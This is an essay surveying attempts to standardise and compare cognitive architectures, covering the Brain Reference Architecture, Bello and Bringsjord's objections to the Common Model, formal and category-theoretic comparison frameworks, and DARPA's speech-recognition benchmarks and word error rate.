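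The *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) explains how to enter all this in a spreadsheet. A contributor first registers a project and lists the research papers it relies on. On the next sheet, the contributor identifies each circuit, preferably with a label from a brain atlas's list of 3,316 entries, and records whether each uniform circuit excites or inhibits the cells it reaches.

On the sheet for connections, the contributor enters which circuit sends signals to which, the species, the measurement method, and the sentence or figure in a paper that shows the connection. The spreadsheet then calculates a credibility score between 0 and 1 based on the journal, the type of article, the species, the method, and how closely the areas in the paper match the circuits in the entry. Together, the circuits and connections map where signals travel in the brain.

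On another sheet, the contributor writes down the function of a whole region, then divides that function into smaller ones until each belongs to a software component that corresponds to a circuit. The result is a "hypothetical component diagram", a software design with the same wiring as the anatomical map.

At this stage it is easy to confuse what a circuit can do with what the designer wants it to do. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) gives the example of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, which can act as a switch anywhere in the brain. Whether the brain uses a particular switch to choose between actions depends on what the switch's inputs and outputs represent, and the contributor has to argue for that interpretation separately.

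#### Assigning functions to circuits

Yamakawa's method for assigning functions has three steps. First, the designer collects anatomical data on a region and settles on its overall function, checking that some design could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. Then the designer lists as many ways as possible to divide that function among the circuits. Finally, the designer rejects any candidate that contradicts what is known from fields such as neuroscience, psychology and evolution.

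Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, whose overall function is reinforcement learning. One group of neurons in the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, corresponds to a software component that calculates the value of possible actions. Another group, in the substantia nigra, releases dopamine and corresponds to a component that calculates the error, which is how much better or worse things are going than expected. If a rat expects two drops of juice and gets three, the error is plus one, and the value of its last action rises. The dopamine connection on the anatomical map becomes the error signal in the software.

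This is a favourable case, because neuroscientists had linked dopamine to reward long before anyone drew the diagram. They usually identify a brain area's function by recording neurons and looking for activity that tracks something recognisable, such as a reward or the animal's location. Yamakawa notes that this works only in limited parts of the brain. His own method can cover almost the whole brain because it relies mainly on the wiring and an assumed overall function. It therefore covers many areas where direct evidence about function is weakest.

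The guide acknowledges that there is "little guarantee" that a component diagram matches the brain. Its data on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, come from humans and other apes, while its data on deeper areas come mainly from rodents. A designer who needs a circuit that the database lacks can also add one and label it "makeshift". This weakens the method, because anatomy is supposed to limit which functions a designer can propose, and here the designer extends the anatomy to suit the function. The credibility scores do not solve this problem, because they rate the evidence that a connection exists, and a designer can still assign the wrong function to a well-documented connection.

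The initiative accepts rival diagrams of the same circuit, even when they contradict each other. According to its guide, listing every candidate that hasn't been ruled out matters more than choosing one, partly because designers may need the alternatives when they connect one region to the next. This is a sensible way to avoid committing too early to an unproven account of intelligence.

#### Building and checking modules

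The shared map is meant to help separate teams combine their work. Suppose one team writes a program that navigates a maze, and another writes one that remembers where it left an object. If they work independently, they may not notice that parts of their programs do similar jobs. If both follow the brain reference architecture, each program may have a component for the same circuit in the hippocampus. The teams can then keep the component that follows the specification more closely, or write a new one that combines the strengths of both. In 2021 such merging was still only planned. It is also harder because the architecture allows rival diagrams, so two teams can assign different functions to the same circuit while both following the specification.

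Within a single project, Yamakawa recommends starting with simple hand-written rules in every component and replacing them with learning components one at a time. Machine-learning components often behave differently from what their designers intended, and introducing several at once makes them much harder to control.

The brain reference architecture comes closer to providing a conformance test than the Common Model does. Yamakawa describes four ways to evaluate software, based on whether its structure matches the anatomical map, whether each component behaves as the design requires, whether its activity resembles that of real neurons, and how well the whole system performs. Testers might also disable a component and compare the result with the effects of a brain injury. Software could match the map and meet the design requirements but still misrepresent the brain if the specification is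 wrong.

The initiative opened BRAES (2023), a website for submitting and sharing the data, in February of that year. Software checks the format of each submission, and then experts review it. By October 2024 the manual also provided for a language model to assess contributors' explanations of how their designs work. The model may catch an explanation that makes no sense, but it cannot supply missing evidence about the brain. The Japanese edition, Yamakawa and Tawatsuji's *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (2023), was revised again in September 2025, which appears to be the latest public change to the format.

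The project has drawn some outside interest. INCF's *BRAES*, for example, is a talk about it on the training site of an international neuroinformatics organisation. But no independent group seems to have used the architecture to compare its own systems. The manual's three sample projects, which cover eye movements, the hippocampus and the ability to keep track of one's position while moving, all belong to researchers who have published with Yamakawa.

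Much of the work also remains to be done. Yamakawa's roadmap begins with a map of nearly all of the brain's wiring, followed by matching component diagrams, integrated software, and a search for AGI using that software. The initiative has built a whole-brain database for the first stage. Yamakawa accepts that something may still be missing once all the components work together, and expects any gap to become clear only then.

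### Starting from functions

In *A Model for Artificial General Intelligence*, Williams proposes human-centric functional modelling, a framework that describes what a mind does and leaves open how it does it. The framework is meant to cover every function of human consciousness and cognition. If it does, researchers could use it to express any model of the mind and compare models function by function, even if one runs on rules and another on a neural network. Williams hopes this would let large groups from different disciplines work together and converge on a single understanding.

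The framework is human-centric because people are meant to check its functions by observing their own minds. Readers can test it without first accepting a theory of the mechanisms behind them. But self-observation is a poor way to show that the list of functions is complete. A typist can notice that she remembers a phone number, but probably not when separate keystrokes merged into a single skill, so her list could omit procedural compilation, which the Common Model includes. People also can't use self-observation to check directly whether a machine has a function, so they would have to judge from its behaviour or code.

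Williams's framework includes criteria for general problem-solving ability, so it depends on a definition of AGI as well as on a complete list of functions. Williams then presents a model that is supposed to meet these criteria. Because the same person wrote both the criteria and the model, an independent comparison of the two would be especially valuable, but there is no clear sign that another group has made one.

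The Open General Intelligence framework is closer to an engineering plan. Dollinger and Singleton, who work at the technology companies NTT Data and Baker Street AI, present it in *Creating Scalable AGI* (2024) as a "macro design reference" based on human cognition. They divide a system into executive control, autonomous processing, input and output, short-term memory, long-term memory, and a network that connects the rest. One of their examples is a person walking along a familiar trail. The person walks using autonomous processing and thinks about work using executive control, until a fallen tree blocks the path and the walking requires executive control too.

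A control system decides how much weight each module gets. Dollinger and Singleton write this as

w = softmax(g)

Here g is a list of scores for the modules in the current situation, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. If vision, language and memory score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The paper leaves the difficult part, deciding what the scores should be, to future research, so two systems could use the same equation and respond to the fallen tree in opposite ways.

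The framework's most practical idea is a common interface for inputs and outputs, so that engineers could add a new sensor or a specialised model without redesigning the whole system. Dollinger and Singleton also want standard measurements of how fast a system switches tasks and how well its modules coordinate, so that systems could be compared. They propose tests that combine images with sound or text, and eventually some form of industry certification. The paper specifies no interface that two companies could both implement, and it reports no working system or test results. No outside group appears to have adopted the framework.

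A design built around the weaknesses of current products can quickly become outdated. Dollinger and Singleton justify their modules partly by arguing that AI models typically handle only one type of data, but by the time they published the paper in November 2024, several leading models already accepted text, images and sound.

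## The demand for proof of convergence, and a mathematical way to compare architectures

Anyone who compares cognitive architectures by matching boxes in diagrams needs a way to tell when a match is real. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom relied on their own knowledge of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma when they wrote the Standard Model of the Mind. In 2017 Bello and Bringsjord, of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* that this was not enough. They argued that nobody could yet claim that such a model existed, or use it as a benchmark for other people's work, because it left out consciousness and nobody had proved that the three architectures converge. Their argument is an unusually exact version of the view that foundations must come first, because they specify which foundation is missing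 and what would supply it.

### Looking for consciousness in ACT-R and Soar

The Standard Model describes humanlike minds, and Bello and Bringsjord think the least disputable fact about human minds is that they are conscious for much of their lives. Bello and Bringsjord found little about consciousness in the three architectures and nothing about self-consciousness.

A defender of the Standard Model could say that it already includes consciousness under another name. According to Global Workspace Theory, which Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the mind compete to put information into a small shared workspace. The winning information is sent to all the other processes, and a person is conscious of it. Working memory in the Standard Model also makes its contents available to other modules, so it might be the workspace.

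Bello and Bringsjord accept this for the sake of argument and apply it to ACT-R and Soar. Each buffer in ACT-R can hold only one chunk, a small bundle of information such as the colour and position of a cup, so an ACT-R program with six buffers would be conscious of at most six chunks at a time. Soar's working memory has no limit. If working memory is where consciousness happens, ACT-R is "much less conscious on any given cycle than Soar". The timing would differ too, because ACT-R must retrieve facts one at a time before its rules can use them, while Soar's rules can respond to everything in working memory at once.

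Locating consciousness elsewhere in the architecture causes other problems. Some ACT-R researchers count every long-term memory whose activation is above a threshold as conscious. But many psychologists put the limit of human working memory at three to five items, and a person looking at a busy street seems to see far more than that. Laird suggested to Bello that conscious deliberation might be what happens in the substates Soar enters when it is stuck, but ACT-R has no substates. Bello and Bringsjord conclude that on this account the two architectures would be "incommensurable", which would be impossible if both conformed to the same standard model.

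They are right about the differences. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, calls the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two architectures. ACT-R has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them, and developers often add special buffers for practical applications. Soar can keep these results in working memory, which makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

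However, the two architectures can differ in these ways and still conform to the same reference model. The Standard Model requires a working memory but sets no size for it, and it does not include substates. ACT-R would fail to conform only if the model required conscious thought to happen in substates. The argument is better as a complaint about vocabulary, because "working memory" in the model covers both a handful of slots and an unlimited store. Two researchers who use the term may agree on less than they think.

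Bello and Bringsjord also point out that the search so far has been only for access consciousness, which is information that a mind can use and report. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as smelling a rose. They think the word "mind" traditionally implies phenomenal consciousness, so they suggest either showing where it is in the model or choosing a more modest name, such as "A Standard Model of the Structure and Process of Basic Cognition". The model's present name, the Common Model of Cognition, no longer contains the word "mind".

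### Three replies and a double standard

Bello and Bringsjord expect some readers to reply that the model includes only what researchers agree on, and that researchers disagree about consciousness. They call this a double standard, because researchers also disagree deeply about the nature and function of working memory, which is at the centre of the model. Whatever researchers think consciousness is, they can hardly deny that people process some information consciously and some unconsciously.

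The charge is partly fair. Working memory qualifies for the model because its description is loose enough to fit both ACT-R and Soar, and an equally loose statement about consciousness might qualify too. But a statement that some information is conscious would be less useful to an engineer than one that modules exchange information through a short-term store, because it does not specify which part of the system makes information conscious and so does not describe anything to build.

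Another possible reply is that consciousness is a higher-level power, and the model describes only the basic architecture beneath it. Bello and Bringsjord answer that the model implies the architecture is enough to produce the higher abilities once it has knowledge and skills. Consciousness is neither knowledge nor a skill, so an architecture without it could not acquire it by gaining knowledge and skills.

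The model's features are not presented as enough to produce a whole mind. But the model includes the assumption that planning and other complex behaviour need no extra modules. This amounts to claiming that its features are enough for those kinds of behaviour, so Bello and Bringsjord's answer still has some force.

The last reply is that the model also covers humanlike machines, which may not need consciousness. Bello and Bringsjord respond that much of the model comes from bounded rationality, the idea that people reason with limited time and information. Researchers often explain these limits by how little a person can consciously consider at once, so a model without consciousness loses part of its motivation. Bello and Bringsjord add that a mind that broadcasts information widely can use all its beliefs, values and obligations to make a decision, especially a moral one. This is a good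 reason to build a machine that shares information between its parts, but it does not show that the machine has to experience anything.

#### Later attempts to fill the gap

*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, a 2025 paper by the model's creators and Andrea Stocco, tried to relate the model to four theories of consciousness from neuroscience. It matched the global workspace to working memory, as Bello and Bringsjord had expected. In some versions of global workspace theory, a "spotlight" selects which contents of the workspace become conscious. The paper assigned this role to the cognitive cycle, because procedural memory can examine all of working memory.

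The other theories fit less neatly. Recurrent Processing Theory attributes phenomenal consciousness to local feedback, so the authors would expect to find it in declarative memory, where processing runs in all directions. Integrated Information Theory attributes it to a unified structure of causes and effects, which they locate in the states of working memory. They base this match on problem spaces, which are sets of possible states with operators that move between them. Problem spaces are central to Soar and Sigma, but the authors do not say the same of ACT-R. The attempt to answer Bello and Bringsjord therefore runs into the same difference they found between the architectures.

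The mapping shows that researchers can use the model's vocabulary to discuss consciousness. It was not meant to choose between the theories. The model accommodates rival theories, so it does not settle which part of a mind is conscious.

Self-consciousness is another difficulty. Bello and Bringsjord imagine Paul's colleagues discussing whom they want as director of his research centre. Paul does nothing until he realises that he is their preferred candidate, and then he tries to talk them out of it. Bello and Bringsjord think such cases require tight links between knowledge, skills and architecture, which the model keeps apart. The metacognition proposal by Laird and colleagues partly addresses this by giving a mind information about its own processing. But a record that a memory search has failed still falls far short of Paul's realisation that the others are talking about him.

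### Two theorems about multiplying by one

Bello and Bringsjord's other objection is more general, because it applies to any reference model whose makers claim convergence. They argue that matching the boxes and arrows in diagrams of different architectures proves nothing, and that without a theorem there is no rational reason to treat the apparent agreement as real. Since the model's makers invited the comparison with physics, Bello and Bringsjord expect the kind of mathematical results that physicists can derive.

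They propose starting with something easy. Any architecture for a human-level mind has to be able to represent the arithmetic that American children learn by fourth grade, including the rule that any natural number multiplied by 1 is itself. If ACT-R, Soar and Sigma have converged, their versions of this rule should be equivalent. Bello and Bringsjord do not write the versions out, but they might look something like this in simplified form:

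| Architecture | Notation | The rule, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Chunks with labelled slots | operation: multiply; first: n; second: 1; result: n |
| Soar | Triples of identifier, attribute and value | (m, operation, multiply), (m, first, n), (m, second, 1), (m, result, n) |
| Sigma | Predicates | Multiply(n, 1, n) |

Call these three versions φA, φSo and φSi. Bello and Bringsjord say that at least one of two theorems must hold. Theorem 1 is

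U ⊨ φA iff U ⊨ φSo iff U ⊨ φSi

Here U is a mathematical structure, which consists of some objects and a meaning for each symbol, such as the natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication. The sign ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the structure on the left, and "iff" means "if and only if". So the theorem means that the three versions are all true in U or all false in U.

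Theorem 2 is

φA ⊣⊢ φSo ⊣⊢ φSi

This means that a logician could prove each version from either of the others, using the ordinary rules of first-order logic.

#### What the theorems would prove

Theorem 1 is too easy to satisfy. Suppose U is the natural numbers. ACT-R contains the rule about multiplying by 1, Soar contains the statement that adding 0 leaves a number unchanged, and Sigma contains the statement that there is no largest prime number. All three sentences are true in U, so the theorem holds, even though the architectures represent three different facts. It would also hold if each architecture contained a different false statement.

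One could repair Theorem 1 by requiring the sentences to have the same truth value in every structure, not just in one. The three different facts would then fail the test, because symbols such as + can mean something else in another structure. But in first-order logic, sentences that have the same truth value in every structure are exactly those that a logician can prove from each other, so the repaired Theorem 1 is Theorem 2.

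Theorem 2 is too hard to satisfy on its own because architectures can use different symbols for the same operation. Suppose ACT-R's symbol for multiplication is "times" and Soar's is "mult". ACT-R contains the sentence times(n, 1) = n, and Soar contains mult(n, 1) = n. In logic alone, the two symbols are unrelated. In a structure where "times" means multiplication and "mult" means addition, the first sentence is true but the second is false, because n + 1 is not n. Swapping the two meanings makes the second true and the first false, so neither sentence is a logical consequence of the other.

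The obvious remedy is to add a translation stating that times(x, y) always equals mult(x, y). The proof then takes one line, but it depends entirely on the translation, which somebody has to justify. Adding the axioms of arithmetic as shared background creates a different problem. Once both architectures use the same symbols and axioms, the rule about multiplying by 1 and the statement about prime numbers each follow from the axioms alone. Each can then be proved from the other, so Theorem 2 becomes as easy to satisfy as Theorem 1.

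The contents of these architectures are also difficult to treat as sentences. An ordinary chunk might record that 7 × 1 = 7. To cover every number, a programmer might use a rule with a variable, such as "if the goal is to multiply n by 1, answer n". This rule is an instruction, so it is not true or false until someone translates it into a statement. The translation also leaves out the numbers attached to chunks and rules, although these help determine what the architecture remembers and does.

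Even a perfect proof about this rule would not show that the architectures are alike, because a spreadsheet and a maths textbook can also represent the fact that n × 1 = n. Bello and Bringsjord describe their theorems as a first step and expect researchers to need many more. But more theorems about arithmetic would still concern what the architectures can represent, while the claim of convergence was mostly about how they work, for instance whether they choose one action at a time and how they learn.

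#### Why writing equivalent programs is no shortcut

Bello and Bringsjord anticipate that supporters of the architectures might try to get around the theorems by writing a program in each architecture, as if it were a programming language, and showing that the programs do the same thing. Bello and Bringsjord object that no general procedure can decide whether any two programs, say one in Lisp and one in Prolog, compute the same function.

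This does not rule out a proof for two particular programs. There is no general procedure for deciding what is provable in first-order logic either, yet Bello and Bringsjord ask for a first-order proof. A better objection is that most programming languages can imitate one another, so two programs with the same output are very weak evidence that their languages have a similar design.

### What remains of the objection

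The most specific evidence for convergence since 2017 is of a kind that the two theorems, which are about multiplication, would miss. Laird's 2022 paper compares working, procedural and declarative memory in ACT-R and Soar in detail. He found that both architectures separate data from the metadata attached to it. Rules can examine the data but cannot examine or directly change the metadata. Both architectures also allow modules to report their status, which is the system's only direct information about its own processing.

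The same comparison shows that one description can cover different mechanisms. ACT-R and Soar both select a single action in each cycle, but ACT-R chooses one rule, while Soar chooses an operator, which several rules propose, evaluate and carry out. ACT-R usually has to learn a new rule several times before using it, but Soar can use a new rule after learning it once. Laird reports that nobody can automatically convert programs from one architecture to the other. Some more abstract languages compile into both, though their developers have had serious difficulties with these differences.

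Laird is not a neutral judge of his own architecture and model, but his claims are precise enough for an outsider to check against the software. Bello and Bringsjord were right to want this kind of precision, because in 2017 Laird and his colleagues had not stated how similar two architectures must be to count as having converged, or what finding would show that the architectures had not converged.

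Meeting this part of the objection requires a definition of when two architectures are the same, but not a finished theory of the mind. Even if the three architectures were proved to be the same, the design they share could still be wrong. Settling that requires evidence from people, and the comparison with brain scans was an attempt to provide some for the model's wiring.

The objection also applies less to using the model provisionally than to announcing that researchers have converged. Bello and Bringsjord discovered how differently ACT-R and Soar would handle consciousness when they tried to add it to the shared diagram. The model was useful to them as a common point of reference, even though they thought it lacked a proper foundation. They meant their criticism to be collaborative and thought the missing proofs might be achievable.

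### Earlier formal comparisons

Before anyone can prove that two architectures agree, they need an exact description of each. Gall and Frühwirth write in *A Refined Operational Semantics for ACT-R* that ACT-R had a well-defined psychological theory but no formal account of the underlying computation. As a result, the standard software could include ad hoc technical features that did not come from the theory. They worked on a mathematical description of how ACT-R's rules run, to let researchers analyse programs written for it.

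*Towards a Formal Foundation of Cognitive Architectures* (Ragni, Sauerwald and colleagues, 2018) describes ACT-R and Soar within one mathematical framework. The framework represents an architecture as a set of modules, the chunks they can contain, and the routes information can take between them. It represents a program for the architecture as a set of states and the permitted steps between them.

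They tested the framework on a theory of how people recognise words. Participants first learn a list, and then decide whether each word they see is old or new. According to the theory, a participant recognises an old word with probability D and otherwise guesses "old" with probability g. The chance of a correct answer for an old word is therefore

D + (1 − D)g

If D is 0.6 and g is 0.5, this is 0.8. Ragni and colleagues implemented the theory in both ACT-R and Soar. The two programs looked very different, but the framework showed that they were "response equivalent", meaning they could produce the same responses to the same inputs.

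This formal result is limited. Both programs implemented the same theory, so we would expect their answers to match. Ragni and colleagues also distinguished response equivalence from process equivalence, which requires the steps inside the programs to correspond as well. They did not claim that the architectures were equivalent, and they left out some features of ACT-R, such as the spread of activation between related memories.

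Some later work has concentrated on checking individual programs. The Soar project's list of papers, *Publications*, includes a 2026 method for translating Soar programs into PRISM, a tool for calculating how likely a system is to behave in certain ways. The method can help an engineer decide whether to trust a particular Soar program, but it does not compare Soar with ACT-R or Sigma.

### Architectures as wiring diagrams

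A more ambitious attempt to make comparison exact uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies things through the maps between them. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) want to compare very different AGI designs in one mathematical language. They note that AGI has no single formal definition, but their framework does not need one to compare two designs.

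A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z combine to make an arrow from X to Z. De los Riscos and his co-authors introduce their use of this idea with a car assembly line. Workers have to mount the axle before they attach a wheel, and position the wheel before they tighten its bolts. One can think of each stage as an arrow from the car's condition before it to the car's condition after it. Two stages fit together only if the first leaves the car in the condition that the second requires.

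The plan for the assembly line specifies which stages there are and how they connect, but not how anyone carries them out. One factory might have a worker tighten the bolts one by one, and another might have a robot tighten them all at once. In the same way, an architecture in this framework is a specification of parts and connections, while an agent is an interpretation of it, which assigns an actual process to each part. The interpretation has to preserve the connections. If f is mounting the axle, g is attaching the wheel and I is the interpretation, then

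I(f followed by g) = I(f) followed by I(g)

Mathematicians call a map with this property a functor.

A translation between two architectures also has to preserve connections. Suppose a simple plan has one stage for fitting a wheel, while a more detailed plan has two, positioning the wheel and then tightening the bolts. A translation from the simple plan to the detailed one turns the single stage into the sequence of two. Any factory that can follow the detailed plan can then also count as following the simple one, so working factories carry over in the opposite direction to the translation.

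#### Knowledge and constraints

Wiring alone cannot distinguish every pair of architectures, so the framework has a separate layer for knowledge. De los Riscos and his co-authors describe two doctors who both observe a patient, decide on a treatment, give it and evaluate the result. When a treatment starts to fail, one doctor can conclude that what seemed to be one disease is two. The other can only adjust probabilities within a fixed theory, for instance by lowering the treatment's estimated success rate from 80% to 60%. The doctors have the same wiring but can perform different operations on their knowledge.

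A further layer contains the constraints an agent must satisfy to count as an example of the architecture, and specifies which parts of the wiring use which kinds of knowledge. Together, the three layers formally define an architecture. This definition is a stricter basis for comparison than a diagram because it requires stating what each part receives, what it produces and what conditions it must meet.

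### From reinforcement learning to causal reinforcement learning

The framework's first detailed example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A robot that looks after a greenhouse, for instance, might receive a reward when the plants are at a good temperature. The architecture has three operations. The policy uses the current state and the robot's knowledge to choose an action, such as opening the vents. The environment then turns the state and action into an experience, which includes the reward. An update combines this experience with the old knowledge to produce new knowledge.

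Many systems that are not reinforcement learners could have this wiring, so the framework adds four constraints. The robot's knowledge has to represent how much reward it can expect in future. The policy has to use these expectations. What happens next may depend only on the current state and action, though the state can include information about the past. Finally, the expectations have to be consistent over time, as the Bellman equation requires, so that the value of an action equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards.

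De los Riscos and colleagues show how a simple agent can meet these conditions. It keeps a table with a value Q for every combination of state and action. After each experience, it changes one entry in the table:

new Q = old Q + α(r + γM − old Q)

Here r is the reward, M is the highest value available in the next state, γ is the discount on future rewards, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose the value of opening the vents on a hot day is 2, the reward is 1, M is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The new value is 2 + 0.5(1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2), or 3.3. Under standard assumptions, repeated updates bring the table closer and closer to satisfying the Bellman equation.

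If a neural network replaces the table, all the values are stored in a shared set of weights. When the robot changes the weights to correct the value of opening the vents on a hot day, it may also change the value of opening them on a mild day. The definition of an agent requires the update to have exactly the same effect as changing one entry in the table, and with a network it usually does not. The definition therefore excludes many of the reinforcement learning systems that researchers would most want to compare. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests developing a looser definition.

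Causal reinforcement learning adds a model of what causes what. Suppose gardeners usually open the vents on hot days. The robot may notice that open vents and high temperatures go together, but opening the vents cools the greenhouse. With a causal model, the robot can distinguish seeing open vents from opening them itself. The framework has an extra operation for this called Do, which changes the causal model to show the effect of an action.

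| | Reinforcement learning | Causal reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | One store | Policy knowledge and a causal model |
| Choosing an action | Uses the state and the store | Uses the state, policy knowledge and causal model |
| Learning | One update | Separate updates for the policy and the causal model |
| Working out the effect of an action | No separate operation | Do |
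| Constraints | Four, in mathematical form | The same four, plus others described only in words |

A translation from the simpler architecture to the causal one is easy to sketch if we consider only how the components are connected. The single store maps to the pair of policy knowledge and causal model, and the single update maps to the two updates running side by side. One could then treat any causal agent as an ordinary reinforcement learner by regarding its two stores as one.

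But the combined store may violate a constraint, because ordinary reinforcement learning requires the store to represent expected reward, and a causal model of a greenhouse represents vents and temperatures. The framework allows translations that preserve connections but not constraints, and it has a separate term for translations under which every valid agent remains valid. This distinction is useful because it shows how two architectures can match as diagrams but differ in what counts as a working example of each.

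### What is finished and what is planned

De los Riscos and his co-authors call their work a first step and limit it mainly to architectures. They define an architecture, a translation and, more briefly, an agent. Besides the two kinds of reinforcement learning, they describe the wiring and knowledge of Schema-Based Learning, which stores knowledge in many reusable units, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. They state the constraints mathematically only for ordinary reinforcement learning.

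The paper's section on the properties of architectures and agents opens with a notice that its mathematics is out of date and will be revised. An informal table rates Schema-Based Learning above both kinds of reinforcement learning for reusing information and learning continually, but these ratings do not follow from any proof.

An appendix lists theorems that would make the framework much more powerful, including that causal reinforcement learning can express strictly more than ordinary reinforcement learning and that some universal architecture contains all the others. The paper's work plan still includes proving these results, and some of the statements may need to change. The theorem that ordinary reinforcement learning is a simplified case of causal reinforcement learning assumes that a suitable translation exists, which is a large part of what one would want to prove. Another theorem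 carries agents forward along a translation, although the paper's definition carries them backward. If that theorem were correct, a translation into causal reinforcement learning that preserved the constraints would turn every ordinary agent into a causal one, and it is hard to see where the agent would get its causal model.

The longer-term plans include a mathematical description of environments, a way to connect theoretical properties with test scores, and a shared platform for experiments. Another hope is to find out which structures are necessary or sufficient for general intelligence. At present the framework can describe how a design works but can't be used to decide whether the design is an AGI, since even the greenhouse robot with its table of values is a valid agent under it.

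None of the case studies covers Soar, ACT-R or Sigma, so the framework has not yet been used to provide the proof of convergence that Bello and Bringsjord demand. To attempt that, someone would have to write the Common Model as an architecture in the framework, with its sixteen assumptions as constraints, and write Soar, ACT-R and Sigma as architectures too. They could then look for a translation from the Common Model into each of the three that preserves the constraints. Soar's substates would not prevent such a translation, because it does not have to use every part of the more detailed architecture.

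Such a proof would show very little if the model it started from were too general. A model with a single part that turns perceptions into actions, for example, would translate into almost any architecture. Sigma is a harder case because it uses the same general memory for both skills and facts. Mathematicians might well find a translation from the Common Model to Sigma, since a translation can send two parts of one architecture to a single part of another. Researchers would still have to decide whether an architecture with one memory conforms to a model that requires two.

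## Shared tests in speech recognition before an agreed theory

Bello and Bringsjord wanted proof that different systems share the same structure. Speech recognition researchers in the 1980s instead coordinated by comparing their systems' outputs, although they had no agreed theory of how a machine should understand speech. Their shared tests are the strongest historical evidence that a standard can organise part of AI before its foundations are settled.

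### Pierce's attack on the field

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He compared its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" (quoted in Koch and Peterson's 2024 history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*).

*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises Pierce's argument that people get only a small part of what they understand from the sound itself and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that researchers were having experiences rather than doing experiments,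 and that their work had produced no clear and certain knowledge.

Nobody knew how to give a machine a native speaker's knowledge, but researchers can improve their experimental methods without a theory.

Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for one more programme in the early 1970s. The programme followed the advice of a study group under Allen Newell, which wanted systems to combine six levels of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). Koch and Peterson report that American funders then largely lost interest until the mid-1980s.

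### A competition with common rules

DARPA had no good way to tell which AI projects were working. A history of its computing programme in the 1980s, which Koch and Peterson quote, describes managers judging presentations by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". In 1985 one manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first round in 1987.

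This approach became known as the common task framework, or common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its four parts in modern machine learning: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public ranking.

The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, ran the tests. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the first one. The company BBN had written 2,200 sentences for a naval task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments had recorded people reading them. The Bureau set aside about half the recordings for training. It chose 100 test sentences for each type of system and sent them to BBN and CMU shortly before the meeting where the teams would report their results.

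The rules prohibited tuning a system on the test recordings, but both teams had the full list of sentences. Some of their grammars, which restrict the words that can follow one another, were adapted to that list, so a system could process a recording for the first time with a grammar that already fitted the sentence.

Koch and Peterson say that BBN's statistical system narrowly beat CMU's rule-based one in the 1987 round, and that statistical systems won decisively a year later. Pallett (1988) records details in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that make the first result look less conclusive. BBN tested its system on four speakers whose voices it had trained on. CMU reported a month later on ten different speakers, using a system designed to recognize speech from people it had not trained on, which is harder. Both teams also tested their systems on sentences read by three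 visitors, but BBN's system first adapted to the visitors' voices.

By June 1988 the Bureau had chosen one set of 300 sentences for both types of system. It had also replaced the teams' separate scoring programs with a standard one that combined their best features.

### Word error rate

The main metric was the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

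The reference is the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "show all ships in the Bering Strait" and the system writes "show tall ships in Bering Strait now". A scoring program lines up the two sentences:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | show | all | ships | in | the | Bering | Strait | |
| System | show | tall | ships | in | | Bering | Strait | now |
| Error | | substitution | | | deletion | | | insertion |

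The system made three errors against a reference of seven words, so the word error rate is 3/7, or about 43%. It got five of the seven words right, or about 71%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the inserted word counts as an error but is not in the reference. With enough insertions, the error rate can exceed 100%.

To use even this simple formula, the teams had to agree on what a word is. Under the 1987 rules, "San Diego" was one word and "Bering Strait" was two, because names containing terms such as "strait" were exceptions. BBN's system wrote "San" and "Diego" separately. Without a correction, a scoring program would count one substitution and one insertion, even though the system had recognized the name correctly. Linguistic theory didn't settle the question, but the teams only had to follow the same convention.

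The standard scoring program also had a fault. It chose the alignment with the lowest total penalty, and a substitution carried a smaller penalty than a deletion plus an insertion. When most of a transcript was wrong, the program therefore counted as many errors as possible as substitutions. Pallett reports a simulation by Hunt in which the true insertion rate was 100% and the true deletion rate was 26.9%, but the program estimated them at 73.2% and 0.16%. The bias was very small for accurate systems. Hunt recommended relying more on the percentage of words recognised correctly, which the program estimated well even in this simulation.

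This episode supports the argument for provisional standards. Hunt pointed out the fault after the October 1987 meeting, the first to use the standard program, and Pallett included the criticism in the instructions for the next round. If every laboratory had kept its own scoring method, Hunt would have had to examine each one, and correcting one would not have helped the others.

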